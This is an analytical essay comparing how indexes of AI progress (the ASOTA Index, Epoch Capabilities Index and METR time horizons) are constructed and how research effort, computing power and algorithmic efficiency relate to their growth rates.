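Chaining multiplies the changes, so any steady stream of improvements makes the index grow exponentially. How fast it grows depends largely on which benchmarks are counted in the total. Suppose a database has 3,400 benchmarks, 1,000 of them added in the past year, and ten new records are set each day, with an average improvement of 5%.

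| Version | Change per day | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average improvement only | 5% | 54-million-fold | 14 days |
| Expanding (divided by all benchmarks) | 0.015% | 5.5% | 13 years |
| Renewing (divided by the past year's new benchmarks) | 0.05% | 20% | 3.8 years |

A rough calculation suggests that this choice matters just as much in the real data. The database grew from 50 benchmarks in 2009 to 8,858 in November 2024, doubling about every two years. At that pace, about 29% of benchmarks are less than a year old, and the renewing version grows about 3.4 times as fast as the expanding one. With the expanding version, the ASOTA Index would have doubled roughly every 8.5 to 10 years, almost as slowly as papers and patents.

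Both versions are reasonable, but Douglas and Verstyuk report a doubling time only for the renewing one. There is a sensible reason to prefer that version, and they do not claim to have chosen it for its growth rate. They also take the logarithm of the index and standardize it to equal 1 in 2009, but they do not specify how. Adding a constant to the logarithm would not change the growth rate, but dividing the logarithm by a constant would.

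A new benchmark slows the index at first and speeds it up only if researchers then break records on it quickly. Douglas and Verstyuk want the index to reflect new tests as well as better scores, but in their formula a benchmark's first result has no earlier record to beat, so its only clear effect is to enlarge the total for a year. If researchers in the example had set the same number of records but added 2,000 benchmarks instead of 1,000, the doubling time would have been 7.6 years. With 500 new benchmarks, it would have been 1.9 years.

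### The end of Papers With Code

Douglas and Verstyuk wrote that their index could continue indefinitely, incorporating future advances. They downloaded their data from Papers With Code in November 2024. Codesota, a website that offers itself as a replacement, reports in *Papers with Code* (2026) that Meta shut the original site down in July 2025 and that its address now leads to a list of trending papers on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

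Accounts differ on how much data was lost when the site closed. According to Coursera, the data remain publicly available. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) calls the loss "not fully recoverable" and lists historical benchmark tables as part of it. Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive*, for example, holds a copy of about 2,250 rows of evaluation tables and 576,000 paper records. Because the site is closed, such copies can only be used to trace past results.

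Hugging Face also collects benchmark results. Papers With Code accepted results from any platform, but *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* notes that Hugging Face requires the model to be publicly available on its site and to work with its testing software. These requirements exclude many of the leading commercial systems. *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026) announced that a member of Hugging Face's staff had revived the old site. The revived site launched in May 2026 and had about 3,000 results a week later.

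Language models could make a full reconstruction feasible. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used them to extract 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 papers in one subfield, the study of data arranged as networks. A complete run takes about three days on two graphics cards. In a test on one table, every value that six language models extracted was correct, though some models left out rows.

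Deciding which results belong together is harder. Ritzert warns that the leaderboard may combine results from different test procedures, which even people find hard to tell apart. Such an error would do lasting damage to an index built from record scores, because a score that is too high stays the record until a genuine result beats it, and progress in between goes uncounted.

Continuing the ASOTA Index would thus require a new source and a way to join it to the old one. This is awkward for the renewing version, because its formula divides by zero after a year without new benchmarks. If a rebuilt database then added thousands of benchmarks at once, that version would nearly stop growing for a year, whatever happened in AI research.

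### Capability and difficulty on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids percentage gains altogether. Ho and colleagues developed its method, which resembles the way testing agencies compare students who took different exams. Each AI model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is a logistic curve that rises from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. One more unit of capability raises the score to 73% if the slope is 1, and to 95% if the slope is 3.

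Models that have taken several benchmarks link those benchmarks together. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, a hard one has an unknown difficulty, and both have a slope of 1. Model A scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 0. Model B scores 88% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 2. It also scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must be 2. Model C scores 88% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is 4. This places A and C on one scale even though they never took the same benchmark.

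After removing models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores a complete table would have. Their program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once.

Many scales fit those scores equally well. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves C − D, and so every predicted score, unchanged. Doubling all capabilities and difficulties while halving all slopes also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale arbitrarily, by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, a test of common-sense language understanding called WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

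This steady rise can't be stated as a percentage rate, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. OpenAI's GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and its GPT-5 has 2.65, an increase of 66%. If WinoGrande's difficulty were set at 10 instead of 0, the same models would have capabilities of 11.60 and 12.65, an increase of 9%. On the published index, where GPT-5 is fixed at 150, Epoch AI gives GPT-4 about 126, so the increase is 19%.

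Relative changes in pace are the same whichever version of the scale is used. If the yearly gain doubles on one version, it doubles on every other. Epoch AI therefore treats a change in the index's slope as a sign of faster or slower progress, though it calls the slope meaningless in itself.

An analyst can convert points into a growth rate by tying them to a particular benchmark, but the rate then depends on that benchmark's slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two equally difficult benchmarks. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model needs about 35 more points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. Ten points multiply the odds of success by e^0.8 = 2.2 on WeirdML and by e^2.1 = 8.2 on ARC-AGI. If the best models gained ten points a year, their odds would double about every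 ten months on WeirdML and every four months on ARC-AGI.

The nearly straight line over time is still informative. Ho and colleagues gave their program no release dates or figures on computing power, so the program could not have imposed a trend. However, the size of the steps on the index depends on the assumed logistic curve and on the choice of benchmarks, which probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two, for instance, would double its influence without adding any questions.

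A single number also hides differences between models. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions had an average R-squared of 0.81.

Epoch AI also warns that a model's score may shift slightly even if nobody has retested the model, because each update fits the formula to all the data again. Older scores are uncertain in any case. The 90% interval for the original GPT-4 runs from about 121 to 130, nearly half as wide as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) and GPT-5 (150).

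### From capability points to minutes

To make their units easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues compared them with METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both measures, and kept the rest to check the result:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

The formula's R-squared was 0.85, compared with a median of only 0.62 for the individual benchmarks that had enough data for the same kind of fit. The formula gives GPT-4 a time horizon of 3.8 minutes and GPT-5 one of about three hours.

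A yearly gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55) = 7.6, so the horizon doubles every ln 2 / (3.69 × 0.55) = 0.34 years, or 4.1 months. Ho and colleagues give a doubling time of about 5 months in their main text and about 4 in a footnote. A gain of 0.55 units matches the footnote. Five months would require a gain of 0.45 units, at the bottom of the confidence interval. The top of the interval gives 3.4 months.

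The published index gives a similar conversion. When Epoch AI launched the index, it estimated that 5 points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 apart in the original units and 20 points apart on the published index, so one doubling would be about 4.5 points.

The doubling time from this conversion shows that the two measures rank and space the models similarly. It does not independently confirm METR's doubling time, because Ho and colleagues took the factor 3.69 from METR's estimates.

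### Timing people to measure machines

As Nguyen and Fithian describe it, METR's method starts by measuring how long tasks take people. METR has 228 tasks, mostly related to software engineering, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Each has instructions and a program that checks the answer. Software engineers typically make about four attempts at a task, and METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For example, successes in 30 and 120 minutes give a length of 60 minutes, while the ordinary average would be 75. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

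Each AI system then attempts the tasks several times. METR records only success or failure and ignores how long the system takes. It fits this formula to each system's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b·log₂ t

In this equation, p is the probability of success, t is the task's length in human minutes, and a and b are numbers estimated for each system. At the time horizon, p is 50% and the left side of the equation is zero, so t = 2^(a/b). For example, a system with a = 3.6 and b = 0.6 has a time horizon of 64 minutes. It succeeds on 77% of 16-minute tasks, 50% of 64-minute tasks and 23% of 256-minute tasks.

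METR uses the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index with one change. Ho and colleagues estimate difficulty from AI scores, while METR assumes that a task's difficulty equals the logarithm of the time it takes a human. A system's capability is then a/b, the logarithm of its time horizon, so if capability rises steadily, the time horizon necessarily grows exponentially.

A stricter standard of success shortens the horizon but does not necessarily slow its growth. The system in the example reaches 80% success only on tasks of up to 13 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. If b is the same for all systems, so is this ratio, and both horizons double at the same pace.

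METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, then uses the dates to fit a log-linear trend to the leading systems. Its original 2025 paper gave a doubling time of about seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the last model added to the chart was Anthropic's Claude Mythos, in May 2026. They think it would be difficult to extend the method beyond the longest existing tasks, which take people up to 30 hours.

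### Is a tenfold longer task always harder by the same amount?

METR's formula implies that every doubling of the time humans need for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this with the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from those results, then related difficulty to human time with a flexible curve instead of a straight line.

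The curve is close to straight over most of its length but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes a few minutes. This makes a tenfold increase in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The time horizon's doubling time can change even if AI improves at a constant pace. Suppose the first tenfold increase in the horizon requires one unit of ability and the second requires three, and the best systems gain one unit a year. The horizon then doubles every 3.6 months during the first year and every 10.8 months during the next three. Someone who looked only at the horizon would conclude that progress had slowed by two thirds.

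Nguyen and Fithian checked that the flexible curve was not just fitting noise by predicting results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. Their two models did better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. The curve and the straight line gave almost the same answers for the strongest systems, so the correction matters more for the GPT-4 era than for recent models.

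Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's published horizons with their own estimates of each system's ability, without using the curve to convert ability to minutes. After they adjusted the scale, the two sets were almost identical, with an R-squared of 0.996. METR's chart may therefore measure the ability of AI systems rather well, even where its labels in minutes are wrong. Their result undermines only the idea that each doubling represents the same advance, and they do not dispute that METR's estimates grow exponentially.

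This also matters for forecasts, because nobody knows how difficult AI systems will find tasks that take people weeks, and the curve could flatten or steepen again beyond the present range. Human time may also be a poor guide to difficulty for AI outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own work on video understanding, where human time correlated little with AI success, and a separate study that found the same for a broad range of jobs.

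### Which differences in rate come from construction

The effect of an index's construction is easiest to see when each method is applied to the same progress. Suppose the best system gains 0.55 capability units in a year, and a benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The table shows the gain each method would record and the doubling time if that percentage gain recurred every year. For the ASOTA Index, it shows only the result of the improvement formula, before dividing by the number of new benchmarks.

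| Method | Gain from a score of 50% | Gain from a score of 88% |
|---|---|---|
| ASOTA formula, benchmark reports accuracy | 27% (doubling in 2.9 years) | 5% (13 years) |
| ASOTA formula, benchmark reports errors | 27% (2.9 years) | 39% (2.1 years) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, original units | 0.55 units (no doubling time) | 0.55 units (no doubling time) |
| Time horizon, by the conversion formula | 7.6-fold (4.1 months) | 7.6-fold (4.1 months) |

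The way an index is built can therefore produce, by itself, a gap as large as the one between the ASOTA Index, which doubles in 2.5 to 3 years, and METR's time horizons, which double in months. It is unclear how much of the actual gap this explains, because the two measures also cover different periods and skills. The ASOTA data start in 1998, with the first improvements in 2004, and include thousands of tests of vision, language and games, while METR's tasks mostly involve software. To find out, researchers would have to calculate both measures from the same results.

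The ASOTA Index is also weak evidence that benchmark scores improve faster than papers and patents accumulate. If dividing by all benchmarks instead of the newest ones would bring its doubling time close to ten years, it grows faster than the paper and patent counts only because of that choice. Douglas and Verstyuk's chess series does not depend on the same choice, but it grows faster because it measures strength by the odds of winning.

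Comparisons within one index are more reliable than comparisons between indexes, because the same rules apply to every system. Neither Ho and colleagues nor METR uses release dates to score systems, so their methods do not force scores to rise over time or at a constant pace. A change in the slope of either index is therefore better evidence about AI progress than the slope itself, unless the systems have entered a range where the scale is distorted, as METR's is between 2 and 30 minutes.

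## How much output rises with computing power and researchers

Douglas and Verstyuk explain each year's AI research output by that year's computing power and number of researchers, leaving out how much researchers already know. Economists who study research usually include the existing stock of ideas, because earlier discoveries can make the next one easier or harder. With that addition, a single equation can produce different growth rates for papers and technology.

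### The idea production function

In the standard version, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, the growth rate of technology depends on research effort and on the level that technology has already reached:

growth rate of Z = θ·Z^(−β)·E^λ

Z is the level of technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and stands for the stock of ideas. E is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much faster technology grows when more people work on it at once. If λ is below 1, doubling research effort less than doubles the pace of growth, for example because teams duplicate one another's work.

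The exponent β measures how past discoveries affect the next one. If β is zero, a constant number of researchers can keep technology growing at the same rate forever. If β is positive, each further percent of improvement takes more effort than the last. Economists describe this as ideas getting harder to find. For example, if λ is 1 and technology doubles, keeping the same growth rate takes 15% more effort when β is 0.2 and twice the effort when β is 1.

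Steady growth then requires effort to keep growing. The growth rate is constant only if Z^(−β)·E^λ is constant, which means that

growth of technology = (λ/β) × growth of effort

Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, r. If r is 2 and effort grows by 5% a year, technology grows by 10% a year.

### Eighteen times the effort for the same growth

The best-known evidence that β is positive comes from computer chips. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling transistor density every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

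In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured research effort by adding up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment manufacturers. They divided the total by the average earnings of college-educated men, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. From 1971 to 2014 this number rose 18-fold, while chip density kept growing at a continuous rate of 35% a year. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate therefore fell by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. Dividing this rate of decline, rounded to 7%, by 35% gives β = 0.2, so r is 5 if λ is 1.

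The 18-fold rise depends on whose research spending is counted. The rise is 8-fold under the narrowest measure of the industry's research and 26-fold under a broad one. Counting only Intel's spending gives a 347-fold rise, because Intel was a tiny company in 1971.

Of all the cases in their data, chips are where improvements get harder to find most slowly. Research productivity in chips fell quickly mainly because research effort grew so fast. For the American economy as a whole, they estimate that β is above 3, so if productivity doubled, keeping its growth rate would take more than eight times the research effort.

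"Harder to find" refers only to percentage growth. An essay published by the OECD notes that crop yields can rise by the same absolute amount every year with constant research effort, and some economists would not say that ideas are getting harder to find in that case. The choice between absolute and percentage growth makes a large difference for chips. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million, so the number that each researcher added per year rose roughly 160,000-fold.

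Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) make a more serious objection in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. Bloom and colleagues often infer the number of new ideas from economic growth, which also depends on regulation, competition and other things. Fort and colleagues matched patents to all American private employers from 1977 to 2021 and studied separately how research spending relates to patents and how patents relate to growth. Patents per dollar of research spending rose. When a firm spent 1% more on research, its patents rose by 0.26% at the start of the period and by 0.48% near the end. The link between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker did not weaken either.

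This is good evidence against inferring a shortage of ideas from slow economic growth, but it hardly affects the result for chips, where Bloom and colleagues directly compared research effort with transistor counts. The evidence also relies on patents, and firms may patent more without inventing more. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas might be the ones getting harder to find, though the steady link between patents and growth makes this less likely.

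Their estimates also cast doubt on Douglas and Verstyuk's formula, which implies that doubling both computing power and researchers doubles the number of patents. With an elasticity of 0.48, a firm that doubles its research spending gets only 39% more patents. The estimate is not causal and applies to single firms, so a whole field could see a larger increase, but it does not support the assumption that output rises in proportion to inputs.

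### Estimates for AI and other software

Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* describes how Besiroglu applied this approach to AI in *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?* Besiroglu measured effort by the number of different people who wrote papers, and found that more effort brought no visible rise in the rate of progress. If ten times as many authors produce the same percentage improvement, each contributes a tenth as much. Counting authors leaves out computing power, which also grew, so total effort probably rose even faster than the number of authors and its productivity probably fell further.

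A flat rate of progress does not by itself give a reliable value for r. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, compare four ways to estimate it:

- dividing the growth rate of output by that of effort, which they call the naive method
- linear regression on an approximate version of the formula
- maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed data most probable
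- Bayesian inference, which starts from a wide range of plausible values and narrows it using the data

The data of Bloom and colleagues on the American economy cover 67 years, but effort and productivity rise together so closely that the data are only about as informative as three independent observations for separating λ from β. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that research effort, as Bloom and colleagues measure it, has no effect on productivity. The same problem arises in AI. If effort and performance both grow exponentially, the data show their ratio but not whether one causes the other.

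Erdil and colleagues' best data are for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers test proposed changes by having versions of the program play each other, so the researchers measured effort by the number of tests per day. They measured output by efficiency, which is how much less computation a new version needs to play as well as an old one. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and effort by 23%, and dividing the first by the second gives a naive estimate of 2.4 for r. Maximum likelihood gave 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The naive estimate was about three times too high because the method is valid only when both series have settled into steady growth.

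For four other kinds of software, they had only one overall rate of improvement for each kind, and they used the Bayesian method with the number of authors as the measure of research effort.

| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Estimated r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–22 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), 2015–19 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
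| Solvers for logic puzzles (SAT), 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

The intervals are wide, and they do not include the uncertainty about which researchers to count. The naive estimate for computer vision implies that the number of authors grew at a continuous rate of about 64% a year. This growth is so fast because Erdil and colleagues counted only papers that also involved deep learning, which was then a new field. If the relevant researchers were a broader group growing at 20% a year, the naive r would be 4.6 instead of 1.45.

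In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite a newer study by Ho and Whitfill that gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, but call the uncertainty substantial.

We can use these estimates to test whether one relation explains the growth of both papers and benchmark scores. If papers grow in proportion to research effort, as the evidence on authors and budgets suggests, and benchmark scores measure the level of technology, then benchmark scores should double every 10/r years when papers double every ten. The observed doubling time of 2.5 to 3 years would require an r between 3.3 and 4. With Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, benchmark scores would double every 5.3 to 8.3 years, so the stock of ideas could explain only part of the gap between the two growth rates.

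The test is rough because it assumes steady growth and the same units for technology throughout. Squaring the measure of performance, for example, would double r. Still, the test shows that papers and benchmarks could have a common cause even though they grow at different rates, as long as they don't both grow in proportion to the same effort.

### Can computing power replace researchers?

All these estimates treat effort as a single quantity, although AI research needs both people and computers. Douglas and Verstyuk combine the two with the Cobb-Douglas formula, which fixes how easily one can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, ε, which is the percentage by which firms raise the ratio of computing power to staff when computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. A more general formula allows any value:

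E = (γ·K^((ε−1)/ε) + (1−γ)·L^((ε−1)/ε))^(ε/(ε−1))

K is the computing power used for research, L is the number of researchers, and γ sets their relative importance. Cobb-Douglas is the special case ε = 1. If ε is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a lab can make up for a shortage of researchers with more computing power. If ε is below 1, they are complements, and whichever input is scarce limits how much the other can add. At ε = 0, extra researchers without extra computing power add nothing to output.

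Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated ε from the choices of four AI developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. If a firm buys the cheapest mix of inputs for a given amount of research, then

ln(K/L) = constant + ε·ln(wage / price of computing)

so ε is the slope of a fitted line. With 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year, they got 2.58. At that value, halving the relative price of computing leads a firm to use six times as much of it per researcher and to triple its spending on computing relative to staff. Under Cobb-Douglas, the firm would use twice as much, and relative spending would not change.

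Whitfill and Wu then tried replacing K with the number of experiments a lab can run at nearly the scale of its largest models, since researchers may learn little about a large model by testing a small one. As models grow, each such experiment costs more, even if computing gets cheaper. With this measure, the estimate of ε was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the inputs look like strong complements.

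Neither of Whitfill and Wu's estimates fits a Cobb-Douglas production function, which assumes ε = 1. That value is about 2.4 standard errors below the first estimate and 2.6 above the second, using the larger of the two standard errors they report for each.

The data are too weak to show which definition is right. The headcounts include sales and office staff, and Whitfill and Wu pieced together many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources. Most importantly, they had no yearly figures for research computing. Based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, they assumed every firm always used one third as much computing for research as for training its released models.

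This assumption undermines the second estimate in particular. It forces the number of large experiments to be constant, which Whitfill and Wu warn could make the result badly wrong. It also puts training computation on both sides of the equation, because they use training computation both to calculate research computing and to explain it. The estimate of ε therefore depends entirely on how headcounts changed with prices, and the R-squared of 0.98 is not evidence that the inputs are complements.

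Later work has not settled the question. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed, because small experiments may be uninformative about the largest models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes in its model, rather than estimates, that the tasks that make up AI research are complements.

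The answer affects the growth rate because it determines whether Douglas and Verstyuk's exponent, α, can stay constant. Suppose computing starts at 20% of research costs, ε is 2.58, and computing power per researcher rises a hundredfold, which would take about 13 years at the pace of Moore's law if the number of researchers stayed the same. Computing's share of costs, and with it α, would rise to about 81%. If the inputs are complements, α would instead fall as computing power became plentiful. In either case, a single fixed exponent would not fit five decades of data.

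### Is 0.2 the right exponent for AI?

Douglas and Verstyuk took α = 0.2 from the payroll share of American research companies in 2017. They say this value may not hold for earlier decades, because capital's share of income in the economy as a whole used to be lower. If the same is true of research, their predicted line is too steep in the early years.

For AI labs, the accounting method probably makes α too low rather than too high. It uses payroll's share of value added, which excludes purchases from other companies, and many AI developers rent their computers. Consider a lab that sells $100 million of research, pays $30 million in wages and spends the other $70 million on rented computing. Its value added is only $30 million, all of it payroll, so the method gives α = 0, even though computing's share of its costs is 0.7. Because the method can give a figure that is far too low for companies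 that rent their hardware, 0.2 is not the upper bound that Douglas and Verstyuk take it to be.

The obvious remedy is to use leading labs' actual spending, but public figures are incomplete. Chan and colleagues argue that governments should consider requiring companies to report how much of their research spending goes to staff, to computing for experiments and to computing for AI systems that do research. The estimate for OpenAI mentioned earlier, with exponents of at least about a third for both inputs, suggests that α is well above 0.2 but does not give a precise value.

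Even with complete accounts, computing's share of research spending would depend on what counts as research. A hypothetical lab might spend $1 billion on research staff, $1 billion on computing for experiments and $3 billion on training the models it releases, which matches the reported one-to-three ratio at OpenAI. Computing's share would be 50% if only the experiments count as research and 80% if training does too.

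Predicted growth depends heavily on α. If headcount is constant and computing power doubles every two years, an α of 0.7 makes output double every 2/0.7 = 2.9 years instead of every ten. The table compares this with the faster growth that Epoch AI estimated for the world's stock of AI computing power in 2025.

| α | Output doubles every, if computing doubles every 24 months | Output doubles every, if computing doubles every 7.6 months |
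|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 10 years | 3.2 years |
| 0.33 | 6.1 years | 1.9 years |
| 0.45 | 4.4 years | 1.4 years |
| 0.70 | 2.9 years | 0.9 years |

Benchmark scores double every 2.5 to 3 years. The model matches this rate if α = 0.7 and computing power grows at the pace of Moore's law, and nearly matches it if α = 0.2 and computing power grows as fast as it has in AI. A good fit to benchmark scores cannot show which explanation is right, because the prediction depends only on the product of α and the growth rate of computing power. The higher α and the faster growth cannot both apply in full, because output would then double in under a year. Neither brings the model closer to the data on papers.

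### The comparison with scaling laws

Douglas and Verstyuk offer a second argument for a small exponent. When developers train the same kind of model with more computation, its error usually falls by a predictable amount, a regularity known as a scaling law. If performance is the inverse of the error, the law is roughly

performance = constant × (training computation)^α′

Douglas and Verstyuk report that α′ is usually between 0.05 and 0.15. They consider this range remarkably similar to their own value of 0.2 and treat it as further evidence for their model.

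Small differences between the exponents can mean large differences in doubling time. If training computation doubles every two years, performance doubles every 13 years when α′ is 0.15 and every 40 years when it is 0.05, compared with ten years for α = 0.2. Douglas and Verstyuk also mention a study of reinforcement learning in which α′ reached 0.6.

The scaling-law exponent describes one kind of model on one task, with the method held fixed, while α is supposed to describe a whole field in which researchers use extra computing power to try more ideas and invent better methods. Douglas and Verstyuk acknowledge that the two exponents need not match. A scaling law also doesn't include researchers, so it can't support the claim that they contribute the other 80%.

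The value of α′ also depends on how researchers measure performance, since squaring the measure would double the exponent. In one common form of the law, the error falls separately with the size of the model and with the amount of training data. Computation is proportional to the product of the two, so a developer who doubles the computation can raise each by only about 41%. The exponent for computation is therefore half the exponent for data or model size alone. This calculation doesn't involve payrolls or the number of papers, so the closeness of 0.1 and 0.2 is very weak evidence for a common mechanism.

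### Algorithmic efficiency as an output

Algorithmic efficiency measures improvements in method. It is the inverse of the computation needed to reach a fixed result, so if a new method trains an equally good model with half the computation, efficiency has doubled. It separates the effect of better methods from that of more computing power more directly than a benchmark record does.

The efficiency of language models has grown much faster than the number of papers or patents. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites a 2024 estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient in ten years, compared with a 32-fold gain from hardware under Moore's law. Ho and colleagues more recently estimated an even faster rate, a sixfold improvement a year. They checked it by looking for models that matched the capability of earlier ones with less computation.

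| Estimate | Improvement per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 estimate for language models, over ten years | 2.7-fold | 8 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), fixed capability | 6-fold | 5 months |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 5 to 12 months |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, small models | 1.3-fold | 2.3 years |

The last row comes from experiments showing that efficiency gains depend on scale. For models trained with about 10^16 operations, tiny by current standards, the ten-year gain could be only 20-fold, less than the gain from hardware. At the scale of 2023, 72% of the gain, measured in logarithms, came from replacing the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, with the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and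 training data.

If so, one invention can raise measured efficiency for years, because its advantage grows as developers train larger models. The high rates therefore do not mean that researchers make steady improvements every few months. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test whether their sixfold rate also depends on scale.

Efficiency also makes progress look fast because it is measured in computation. If α′ is 0.1, a sixfold annual gain in efficiency improves performance by only 20% a year. Efficiency then doubles every five months, while performance takes almost four years to double. If training computation also rises fivefold a year, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates for the largest models, the combined effect is equivalent to a 30-fold annual increase in computation, and performance doubles about every two years. That is close to the ASOTA Index, but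 the usual range of α′ gives doubling times from 1.4 to 4.1 years, so a match is easy to get.

Douglas and Verstyuk's formula multiplies productivity by computing power as if the two were separate. If better methods save more computation in larger models, however, buying more computers also raises measured productivity. An analyst who adds up the contributions of hardware and algorithms would then credit researchers with gains they could not have achieved without the extra computing power.

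## Whether the rate is constant, rising or falling

A single doubling time summarizes a series well only if the growth rate stayed roughly constant. If the rate changed, as it did for AI patents after 2012, the doubling time averages two different periods and may describe neither. Analysts disagree most about AI capabilities since 2023. Some see a clear acceleration, and others see the start of a plateau in the same data.

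### Three measures that sped up and one that did not

Epoch AI tested four measures in April 2026: its own capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML's unusual machine-learning tasks. It judged eight curves by how well they predicted results up to six months beyond the data used to fit them.

One curve was a straight line, meaning a constant pace. Another was a line whose slope could change once. Five allowed the pace to keep rising, from a gentle logarithmic acceleration to a hyperbola. The last was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models are trained to work through intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

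Fitting one line to reasoning models and another to other models gave the best predictions across the capabilities index, the time horizon and the mathematics index. On these measures, reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. For WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

Epoch AI repeated the comparison with four ways of choosing the data, and its conclusions held each time. In one, it used only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In another, it drew a line between successive records so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

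The pair of lines that fits best has an advantage over the other curves because it uses analysts' labels of which models are reasoning models. Nobody could have drawn the second line in early 2024, so the pair describes the change well but would not have forecast it.

The WeirdML result is weak evidence against a general acceleration. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. Models also get just five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent training.

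Epoch AI's more important caution is that the three measures that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. That makes it easy to train models on these subjects by trial and error, and developers have deliberately targeted them. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up at all.

### Dating the change

Two earlier analyses put the change in the spring of 2024. Ho and colleagues fitted two connected lines to the best scores on their capability scale, estimating the break point along with the lines. In the best fit, the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year in April 2024. By their conversion formula, the time horizon would have doubled every 6.4 months before the break and every 3.3 months after it.

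This result is not strong evidence on its own. The speed-up is 1.95-fold, just short of the twofold threshold that Ho and colleagues had set for detecting an acceleration. Their method also falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none.

Epoch AI ran a similar analysis on its published index, using models from December 2021 to December 2025. The best-fitting breakpoint was 8 April 2024, when the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% interval for the speed-up is wide, from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, because only 17 models had set a record. Two lines fit the data better than one even after a penalty for the extra parameters, and also did in 80 to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on the penalty. Epoch AI did not compare the two-line fit with a smooth exponential curve.

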